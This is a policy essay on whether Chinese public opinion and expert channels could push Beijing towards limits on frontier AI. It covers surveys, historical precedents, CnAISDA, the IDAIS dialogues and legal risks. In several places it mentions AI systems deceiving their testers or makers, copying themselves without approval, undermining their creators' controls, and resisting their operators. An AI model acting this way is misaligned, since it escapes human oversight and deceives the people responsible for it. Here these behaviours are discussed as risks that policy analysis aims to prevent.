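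Of these students, 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85.3 percent wanted the government to regulate it. Most (60.7 percent) said AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.7 percent said it would. But only 17.3 percent agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and when the students ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

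The students' last-place ranking of AI means less than it seems to. Americans who answered a nearly identical question from the research group Rethink Priorities also ranked AI lowest. And when the Chinese students ranked the risks of AI itself, more of them put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance. The survey also took place more than two years before models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026, so the students' views may have changed.

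Support falls when a question mentions a downside. The students opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems by 43 percent to 35 percent, whereas Americans favoured one in several polls. The Jamestown Foundation article also cites a poll of Chinese respondents by the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng Yi runs in Beijing. Over 90 percent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance, but only 27.4 percent supported a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

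The highest figure for concern about loss of control is also the least reliable. In a March 2024 survey by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued development of AI might lead to loss of control. Concordia AI points out that over two thirds of respondents were under 35, that it is unclear what "loss of control" meant, and that respondents were not asked how they would weigh the dangers against the benefits.

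### Why the answers may mislead

Most of these polls took place online, where poor and rural people are hard to reach. Ipsos has long described its Chinese samples as more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Quotas for age, gender or region help, but people who join online panels are probably still more comfortable with technology than their neighbours.

Some respondents also avoid criticising the government. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found over 90 percent support for the party when they asked directly. When they hid individual answers by asking people only how many statements on a list they agreed with, support fell to between 50 and 70 percent. AI is a less sensitive subject, and Nick Corvino, who helped run the student survey, recalled that respondents seemed relaxed and mostly amused. But a question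 about whether current safeguards are sufficient is partly about the government, so the 69 percent figure is probably too high.

Even sincere answers may have little to do with catastrophe, because "risk" can mean a scam, a leaked photograph or a lost job. Chinese respondents to KPMG's survey most often reported inaccurate output, which 62 percent had experienced, and 86 percent wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. A government could fully meet these concerns without testing frontier models for deception.

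Optimism about AI is also hard to interpret. Asterisk traces Chinese enthusiasm for AI partly to the layoffs of the late 1990s, when over 24 million state-sector workers lost their jobs and everyone else learned to adapt quickly or be left behind. Some people may rush to learn AI because they expect it to take jobs. The usual poll questions cannot distinguish them from real enthusiasts, so polls may overstate how content people are.

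Censorship affects what information people have about AI. According to The Star, posts about self-driving car crashes have attracted wide attention and then disappeared, while state media have compared people worried about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddites. China also has no independent trade unions, which are among the loudest critics of AI elsewhere. Attitudes may be changing anyway, since the East Asian Institute (2025) reports that younger Chinese are less likely than older people to see science and technology as a source of personal improvement.

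Taken together, the surveys are good evidence that China has no mass movement against AI and that most people there trust the state to manage it. They are much weaker evidence of how people would react to a serious accident.

### How public concern reaches a one-party government

Chinese leaders watch public opinion even though they do not face competitive elections. Officials monitor social media, run complaint hotlines and commission private polls, and local officials can lose a promotion if protests break out in their district. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) reports a test of this responsiveness in which 2,103 county governments received requests for help. About a third responded, and counties were more likely to respond when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

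*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment in which volunteers reported Chinese firms that broke pollution limits. Public complaints on social media reduced violations more than private ones did, and regulators worked harder when the researchers added likes and shares to the posts.

But the party tries to stop people organising. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that censors often left harsh criticism online and deleted posts that might bring people together to act, even posts that supported the government. Gittings adds that Chinese environmental campaigners find it safer to challenge local policy than national policy.

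This system is poorly suited to dealing with catastrophic AI risk. When a factory poisons a river, neighbours can complain and a local official can fine it. Frontier AI, by contrast, is a national priority, and nobody has yet suffered a catastrophe caused by it. Three earlier cases show what it took to change national policy.

### Beijing's air

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing put an air monitor on its roof and began to publish hourly readings on Twitter. The monitor measured PM2.5, particles small enough to get deep into the lungs. The Chinese authorities did not yet report PM2.5 levels to the public. Residents could now compare the official description of a day's air with a measurement taken a few kilometres away. In November 2010 the reading went off the scale, and the automated feed labelled the air "crazy bad".

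Chinese users passed the readings on, and in 2011 Pan Shiyi, a property developer, asked his millions of Weibo followers whether China should adopt a PM2.5 standard. Tens of thousands voted, nearly all in favour. Early in 2012 the government adopted one and Beijing began to publish its own readings. Officials still resented the embassy's readings, and in June a deputy environment minister told foreign missions to stop publishing theirs. After extreme smog in January 2013, the State Council issued a national action plan in September. By 2017 Beijing's average PM2.5 had fallen by about a third.

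*US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits* (Jha and La Nauze, 2022) uses satellite data to compare cities before and after American embassies installed monitors, and estimates that the readings reduced PM2.5 by two to four micrograms per cubic metre. Most of these cities are outside China, but if the effect in Beijing was similar, the embassy monitor explains only a small part of the fall of about 30 micrograms there.

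Public concern was a major reason policy changed in this case, and the readings let people make precise demands. It also helped that leaders and their families breathed the same air, and that the central government had its own reasons to want accurate readings, which helped it control local officials. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of larger particles jumped by 35 percent when automatic monitors replaced figures from those officials.

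Unlike smog, AI risks such as a model learning to deceive its testers are not something citizens can see for themselves.

### "Under the Dome"

Chai Jing, a former state television journalist, released her documentary about air pollution online on 28 February 2015. She paid for it herself and opened it with her fears for her baby daughter. The film drew more than 150 million views within days. The new environment minister, Chen Jining, praised it and compared it to *Silent Spring*, the American book that helped start the modern environmental movement. The film disappeared from Chinese video sites about a week after its release, during the annual session of the national legislature.

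Chai's film probably did not cause the clean-up that followed, because the government's campaign against pollution was already under way. The government had issued its action plan in 2013, the premier had declared war on pollution in 2014, and a tougher environmental protection law had taken effect in January 2015. The film spread widely partly because it supported this campaign, which the leadership had already approved. Public concern was plainly enormous, but it is hard to find a major policy that the film caused.

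The film's removal is more informative. Chai said state oil companies had too much influence over fuel standards, and she urged viewers to report polluters. A minister had praised the film and its message was close to official policy, but she still could not keep it online once it drew a huge audience. Someone who made an equally successful film about runaway AI would be criticising an industry the party wants to expand, and would have less protection.

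### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The People's Daily website published an article celebrating the news, then deleted it. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy, and colleagues from around the world condemned it at a summit in Hong Kong that week. The science ministry ordered He to stop his work.

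A court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. A year later the legislature made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

Many ordinary people were angry too, but public opposition to the technology cannot explain the law. Earlier in 2018, a Sun Yat-sen University poll of about 4,700 Chinese people found that more than 60 percent favoured legalising gene-edited children if the aim was to treat or prevent disease, according to MIT Technology Review. The government moved faster than any campaign could have made it move, because it was embarrassed in front of the world and Chinese scientists feared for their reputation and funding.

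The case of the gene-edited babies is the closest precedent for AI, because the danger was technical and experts raised the alarm. A serious incident with a Chinese model that shocked Chinese scientists and humiliated the government abroad could have a similar effect. But China lost almost nothing by banning gene-edited babies, and it would give up much more by restricting AI, which its leaders expect to drive the economy and strengthen the army.

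### The case for mass outreach

Supporters of a public campaign can cite the seven-country survey, in which Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Supporters would expect this correlation, but it is across all countries and does not prove that making Chinese citizens more fearful would change their preferences.

News coverage can also shift public opinion. In a 2025 survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy had some respondents first read news reports about trade with the United States. Those who read nothing gave the United States 40.7 points out of 100, compared with 35.3 for those who read negative reports and 49.8 for those who read neutral ones. If a few articles can change how people feel about a rival power, articles about AI could probably change how they feel about AI, although the effect may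 not last.

The government responds to some public worries about AI. The Star reports that officials promised an action plan on AI and employment in January 2026 and have ordered companies to keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions. Trust in the state could strengthen public pressure, because people who believe the government has AI under control will blame it if they turn out to be wrong. This gives leaders a reason to prevent visible failures.

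Chinese leaders who wanted an agreement with Washington would also find it easier to defend if citizens understood the danger from AI. The public is not opposed to deals in principle. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) covers a survey of 2,506 mainland adults, taken from late October 2025 to early January, and quotes the survey report's finding that they were "ready to deal but not back down".

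### The case against, and the problem of first impressions

The main objection is that campaigners cannot control which fears they raise. Alarm about AI in general would probably turn into demands for action on fraud, fake videos and jobs, which the government already finds easier to deal with. More concern could also lead to stricter national rules without an international agreement, because Chinese respondents prefer national regulation.

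Warnings do not always change behaviour. In 2026 the Chinese state repeatedly warned people about the security risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on users' own devices. According to Asterisk, thousands of people, including retirees and housewives, still queued outside tech companies' offices to have it installed. Alarming language does not spread by itself either. A 2023 State Council document described the survival of human civilisation as an issue that must be squarely faced, but Gittings found that later Chinese commentaries rarely took up the point.

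Foreigners would face additional obstacles. Chinese law restricts what foreign groups may do in the country. In the Tsinghua institute's survey, 79 percent of respondents thought America's core strategy was to contain China. Many Chinese people would therefore see an American warning about Chinese AI as part of that strategy.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a more general argument for caution in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Todd argued that the first popular account of an idea in a new language tends to stick, because journalists copy its terms and early followers attract people like themselves. This makes a bad name or a crude summary very hard to withdraw. He preferred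 to start with a few people who know both the ideas and the culture well, and to delay mass outreach until they had worked out how to explain the ideas.

One reply is that if careful people wait, the audience will still form a first impression, but from films, company marketing or a hostile summary of a foreign debate. Another is that speakers of a language can correct their own mistakes, especially when many educated readers can consult the English originals. Both replies are stronger for AI risk in 2026 than they were for effective altruism in 2018, because a first impression has already formed. Chinese officials have their own term for loss of control and have published three versions of a framework that discusses it.

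Todd's advice to begin with a few knowledgeable people still fits the evidence. Sheehan traces Chinese concern about frontier AI to prominent scientists and policy advisers who began discussing it publicly around 2020, well before most citizens had used a chatbot. Their ideas reached official documents without a mass campaign. Corvino also warns that the views of citizens and the party can differ, and can even be opposed.

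Public opinion in China therefore looks like a weak way to get limits on frontier AI, at least until something goes visibly wrong. The air-quality case suggests regularly publishing comparable safety results for named Chinese models, as a cheaper form of outreach than a mass campaign. Chinese scientists and journalists could use these results as Beijing residents used the embassy's readings. The results would be most influential if a Chinese institution did the measuring, because officials could object to foreign measurements, as they did to the embassy's monitor in 2012.

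## Who can carry the message, and through which channels

To repeat what Chinese scientists achieved without a mass campaign, a messenger has to reach a small number of officials and have their trust. An American campaign group usually has neither access to these officials nor their trust. A Tsinghua professor may have both, but could lose them by seeming to speak for foreigners.

### How ideas reach the leadership

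The most prestigious route is a lecture at a Politburo study session. Party staff choose the speaker and review the text beforehand, so the speaker has little chance to say anything unexpected.

Two scientists have lectured the Politburo on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke in 2018. In a 2021 paper, as Sheehan recounts, Gao and his co-authors argued that if machines improved themselves far beyond human ability, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the second lecture in April 2025. That July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before.

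These two cases don't prove that the Politburo has heard a warning about runaway AI. Gao wrote his paper after his lecture, and in 2024 he described human-level AI as a distant possibility. Zheng may well have told the Politburo in April what he told the conference in July, but the party does not publish the lectures.

Think tanks, universities and the state news agency Xinhua have a more routine channel, the short internal reports for officials called *neican* (内参). A leader who likes one may write a comment in the margin, called a *pishi* (批示), and ministries then have to act on it. Academicians can also send proposals through their academies. Think tanks treat a leader's comment as a mark of success, so their staff have a reason to write about what leaders already want to know.

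Outsiders cannot submit such reports, but they can supply the evidence that goes into them. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the essay drew on the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, and pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model. The essay was public, but people who also write for the security services had evidently found a foreign scientific report useful.

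Ministries also have advisory committees, and one of these provides the clearest evidence of expert influence. In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee, led by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Two years later Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words. Sheehan reads this as the leadership endorsing the experts' principle. He is probably right, although Chinese leaders had been calling for "controllable" AI for years, and the committee's wording is general enough that two groups could have written it independently.

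State media mostly carry messages from the leadership, not to it. Editors print what the leadership has approved, and lower officials learn from it which subjects are safe to discuss. Once a subject has been approved, scientists can speak about it too. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) reports that 16 scientific and technological associations jointly called for global AI governance in April. The China Association for Science and Technology announced the appeal, which asked for safety, public benefit and inclusiveness.

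A few foreigners are eminent enough to meet leaders in person. In July 2025 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen had praised "Under the Dome" when he was environment minister. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, as he did in his public speeches that week, but the official summaries of the meetings don't mention any specific risk.

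Academics have long had more say over AI policy in China than company executives have, whereas executives dominate the American debate. The academics' advantage may be shrinking. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, both Xi and Premier Li Qiang met its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and scientists who urge caution now have to compete for influence with founders who can promise growth.

Foreigners find it hard to tell which of these channels matters most. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan warns that parts of his map are informed speculation because turf wars inside the Chinese government are so hard to see from outside.

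### How China got a safety institute that tests nothing

The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best-documented case of Chinese experts persuading the state to act on frontier AI. Singer and colleagues reconstructed the founding for the Carnegie Endowment from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

In November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park that China also attended, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced AI models. This led some Chinese experts to want a counterpart in China. At a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July, the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, which some experts took as a sign that the leadership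 might be receptive.

Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations presenting a similar body, with almost the same name that the state later adopted. The state made no official decision for months.

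The experts who prevailed were well connected. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, had received a public letter of praise from Xi. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI with American think tanks for years. She became CnAISDA's most visible advocate, though her name is not on its website.

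They could offer the government two arguments, one about danger and one about status. At the launch, they presented a document calling for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Other countries' institutes had also formed an international network that did not include China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as a bid for "a seat at the table". Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, although they think the experts' own concern is genuine.

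CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led a high-level Chinese delegation to the summit, but that the delegation kept a low profile.

The state allowed the experts to represent China in meetings outside the United Nations, although Beijing usually prefers to discuss such matters within the UN. But it withheld most of what makes the British institute useful, which had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA appeared to have no separate budget, dedicated staff or mandate to test models. Its website was only in English, and the listed phone number was at Tsinghua. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The government also avoided choosing between rival institutions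 by including many of them. One, a research centre under the industry ministry, had done little on AI safety and may be there to represent industry.

Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The results were mixed. CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary session on safety, where Huo Fupeng of the planning commission became the first official to confirm publicly that CnAISDA had government support. The head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which helps set Chinese technical standards, warned that AI could help people build chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The session also produced the updated company commitments, which added a promise to join international safety dialogues. But the published summary of Li Qiang's speech resembled his remarks from the year before,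 and the conference's action plan named no government body to carry out its safety proposals.

A year later CnAISDA was still mainly a place to talk. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a meeting it held in July with more than 70 participants, including science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegates from the United States and Britain. Yao introduced his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for grading how well organisations manage safety. These are steps towards common tests, but the institutions are developing them on their own, and none of the institutions can stop a model's release.

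The experts thus succeeded by tying their concern to something the government already wanted. This gave them a platform, but it did not get the government to prioritize safety, which the awareness argument depends on.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Many of the same people meet Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua, started the series in 2023. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports five meetings so far. Each has produced a joint statement.

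| Meeting | Main request |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | An international process to coordinate on advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross, and registration of the most powerful models |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that others can verify, safety assurance from developers, and research on AI that is safe by design |
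| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The first statement was broad. Its signatories wanted governments to rein in "reckless competition" and warned that future systems might escape human control. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reproduces the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

The Beijing meeting was more precise. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things. The signatories wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on an international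 audit of the rules in the seller's home country. They also asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from its Venice meeting, proposes that countries set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, then draft a common contingency plan. Before releasing a model above a certain capability, its developer would have to make a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the system is safe.

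The Shanghai signatories, who included Hinton, Fu Ying and a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun, wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' controls. Earlier statements had mostly described such behaviour as a future possibility.

The London statement focuses more narrowly on AI-driven attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. They said the United States and China in particular had a responsibility to coordinate, and asked for legally binding thresholds above which a model would have to be tested before release. Near the end, they said today's cyberattacks should also warn people about the further danger of loss of control.

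The clearest trace of these statements in China is in CnAISDA's launch document. The scientists in Beijing had asked that governments be able to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Eleven months later, CnAISDA wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version is even closer, because it uses 分发, which means "distribution". CnAISDA also wanted agreement on red lines, as the Beijing statement had, and on early-warning thresholds, as the Venice statement had. The overlap is unsurprising, since Yao and Xue had signed earlier IDAIS statements and their institutes hosted the launch. A body with state support had adopted language from a private meeting, though that language had not become law.

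Ideas have also travelled from China to the West. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several policy advisers, with Xue as lead drafter, published a report that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the scientists in Venice used the same idea in the title of their statement.

The red lines have reached Chinese developers through a voluntary framework, released in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It covers self-replication, strategic deception, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, much like the list from Beijing. An accompanying report tested 18 leading models against the framework's warning levels. But no Chinese regulator has made the red lines binding, and no government has adopted the audit-for-market-access plan or the one-third rule for safety research.

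Nobody has shown that the London statement also influenced governments, though the timing could suggest it. A month later, Bessent said the planned US-China talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which is almost exactly what the scientists had asked for. But officials in both countries had already seen what the newest models could do in a cyberattack.

### What Yao, Zeng and Xue tell their audiences

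Yao, the best known of the Chinese signatories, has given his bluntest warnings at home. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". By July 2026 he was speaking in more measured terms about the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He has also made the subject attractive to local officials by arguing that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important hubs for AI safety governance (Yicai Global, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

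Zeng Yi, a specialist in brain-inspired AI, has gone furthest towards supporting a slowdown. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. In April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, he said there was no practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

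Xue Lan, whose field is public policy, talks more about institutions. On the same panel, he complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. But he also co-authored a paper with Yao, Hinton and Bengio that warned of large-scale loss of life and possible human extinction.

All three seem sincere, since they have repeated the warning for years to audiences at home and abroad. But they are a small, self-selected group, and the same names keep recurring. Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, all sat on the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026, according to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The five IDAIS statements, the safety institute and the Singapore report come partly from the same circle of people, so they are weaker evidence of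 a broad Chinese consensus than they appear.

### Concordia AI and other go-betweens

Scientists at this level meet a few times a year, and Concordia AI does much of the work between meetings. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement and was on the Singapore steering committee. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report.

Concordia AI brings foreign researchers to Chinese audiences. It held a forum at the 2024 World AI Conference, with Zhang Ya-Qin and Bengio among the experts (Concordia AI, 2024), and another in 2025. It also helps write technical documents, including the Shanghai laboratory's risk framework. Its English newsletter translates Chinese officials and scholars whom few Americans would otherwise read.

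It can also bring together people who would find it hard to invite each other. During the 2025 conference, Concordia AI held a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it, which gave Chinese participants some protection.

Concordia AI's publications are among the best sources on Chinese AI safety, but the organisation also promotes the activities it describes. Because it depends on the goodwill of Chinese laboratories and officials, it has little room to criticise them publicly. Its own count tempers the impression of rapid growth. It found 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than 100 smaller forums at the 2025 conference, compared with 15 the year before.

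BAAI, a government-backed institute that builds advanced AI, has played a similar part. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* judges that its most significant contribution to safety is probably international cooperation. Western safety researchers have spoken alongside Chinese scientists at its annual conferences. The organisers of IDAIS also keep up contacts between meetings. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) reports that they met experts from Tsinghua, CnAISDA and CAICT in March, a month before the London meeting. Such contacts probably bring ideas closer to regulation than a joint statement alone would, because CAICT works on the standards and tests that companies use.

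### A precedent: Soviet scientists and missile defence

The scientists in Beijing recalled in their 2024 statement that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The strongest example is the Soviet Union's reversal on missile defence.

Scientists from both blocs began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. In 1964 a smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, began holding private discussions. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side. The Soviet members included Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme.

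One of their subjects was anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming warheads. To Soviet leaders, ABMs seemed plainly good because they destroyed weapons, not people. The American scientists argued that if one country defends its cities, its rival will fear losing the ability to retaliate and will build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Extra missiles were cheaper than extra interceptors, so both countries would spend more and end up no safer. In a crisis, the defended country might strike first, hoping its interceptors could stop its rival's few surviving missiles.

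Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The Soviet participants were unconvinced, and one of them, General Nikolai Talensky, published a defence of anti-ballistic missiles later that year. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin angrily rejected it.

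A year later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both missiles and defences. Formal talks began in November 1969. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives and interviews, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence. The treaty rested on reasoning the Americans had been explaining since Udaipur, and men like Millionshchikov were senior enough to take it to the leadership. The study group also discussed ABMs in Moscow in December 1967, between Kosygin's refusal and Gromyko's announcement.

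Andrei Sakharov, a leading scientist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967 urging it to accept the American proposal. He did not attend the Pugwash meetings, so his letter suggests that the idea could have reached Moscow without them.

The rival explanation is that Soviet interests had changed. The ABM system around Moscow was behind schedule and could not defend against missiles that carried several warheads. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build an ABM system, and Soviet leaders had reason to expect that it would be better than theirs. Gromyko made his announcement days after the US Senate voted to keep funding the American system. The Soviet Union was also catching up in long-range missiles, so a deal would no longer leave it far behind.

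These interests explain the timing better than the meetings do. Soviet leaders resisted the argument for more than three years, then changed position within a year of the American decision to build. Interests are less helpful in explaining why they accepted limits on defence instead of trying to match the American system. The scientists probably mattered there, because they had given their government a reason to see a treaty as something better than an admission of weakness.

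If that is right, the precedent favours Chinese messengers who can show that an unrestrained race would hurt China, over those who only warn of danger. But China's position today differs from the Soviet Union's in important ways. The Soviet scientists came from the same establishment that designed the weapons, whereas the most advanced Chinese models come from companies that Yao and Xue do not run. Giving up ABMs saved the Soviet Union money, because they were expensive and earned nothing, while limits on AI would reduce China's growth. The Soviet Union was also close to parity in missiles when it agreed, and China still trails in AI. Finally, launch sites and large radars could be counted by satellite, but satellite images cannot show what a model has learned.

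### Legal and personal risks

Under a law in force since January 2017, a foreign non-profit that wants to spread a message in China must either register an office with the police, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. If it has done neither, Chinese organisations may not take its money for activities in China. Foreign non-profits may not raise money in China or engage in political activities, and the police can inspect their premises and question their staff.

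The law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between research institutes in science and engineering, which fall under other rules. This gives professors more room to work than activists, and makes a joint seminar at Tsinghua much easier to arrange than a campaign office in Beijing.

The counter-espionage law is a greater danger to individuals. Since July 2023 it has covered not only state secrets but any documents or data "related to national security and interests", a phrase lawmakers left undefined. A Chinese researcher who sent a foreign colleague unpublished results on a domestic model's cyber skills might fall under the law. Ordinary contact with foreigners can also become dangerous. Dong Yuyu, an editor at the party newspaper Guangming Daily, had met foreign diplomats and journalists for years. Police detained him in 2022 after he had lunch with a Japanese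 diplomat, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for espionage.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Meetings in London or Singapore are easier for all participants.

American suspicion also makes contact harder. During the Cold War, a US Senate subcommittee examined the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative pursued academics over their Chinese ties. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The Commerce Department has since put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to it. The listing does not forbid conversations about safety, but Singer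 and colleagues expect it to hinder contact with CnAISDA's members. They also cite proposed legislation that would restrict joint AI research with China.

Chinese scientists run a further risk if colleagues or officials think they are repeating a foreign message. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* identifies the organiser of IDAIS as an American non-profit, and a suspicious official could easily use that against scientists who take part. Prominent experts often pair their warnings with a defence of Chinese interests. In a newspaper article introducing CnAISDA, Fu Ying asked the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks and argued, against Bengio, that open-source models, a Chinese strength, are safer in some ways than closed Western ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing and incidents but says China would not accept safety rules written unilaterally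 in Washington.

They may believe all of this, but it also protects them. A foreign campaigner who presents Yao or Zeng as an ally against Beijing's AI policy weakens that protection.

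## What to say, and how a warning can backfire

China's leaders read only a page or two from even an adviser they trust. The wording matters because an official can believe AI is dangerous and still draw an unhelpful conclusion, for example that China should ban American software or spend more to get ahead.

### Which danger to lead with

Misuse is the easiest place to start. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends that the Chinese and US governments begin with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and probably has a good sense of what Chinese officials will accept. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation close to the cyberspace regulator, sets similar priorities in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).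 Its experts consider crime and misuse, false information and threats to critical systems the most pressing concerns, and write that nobody yet understands well enough what could trigger a catastrophe.

Misuse is also easy to demonstrate, and an official can find it worrying without a theory of machine goals. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that within eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it.

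But Beijing has already begun to act on misuse. The usual remedies, such as restricting access and blocking dangerous requests, depend on the model's operators controlling it. An official could adopt all of them and still be unprepared for a model that resists its operators.

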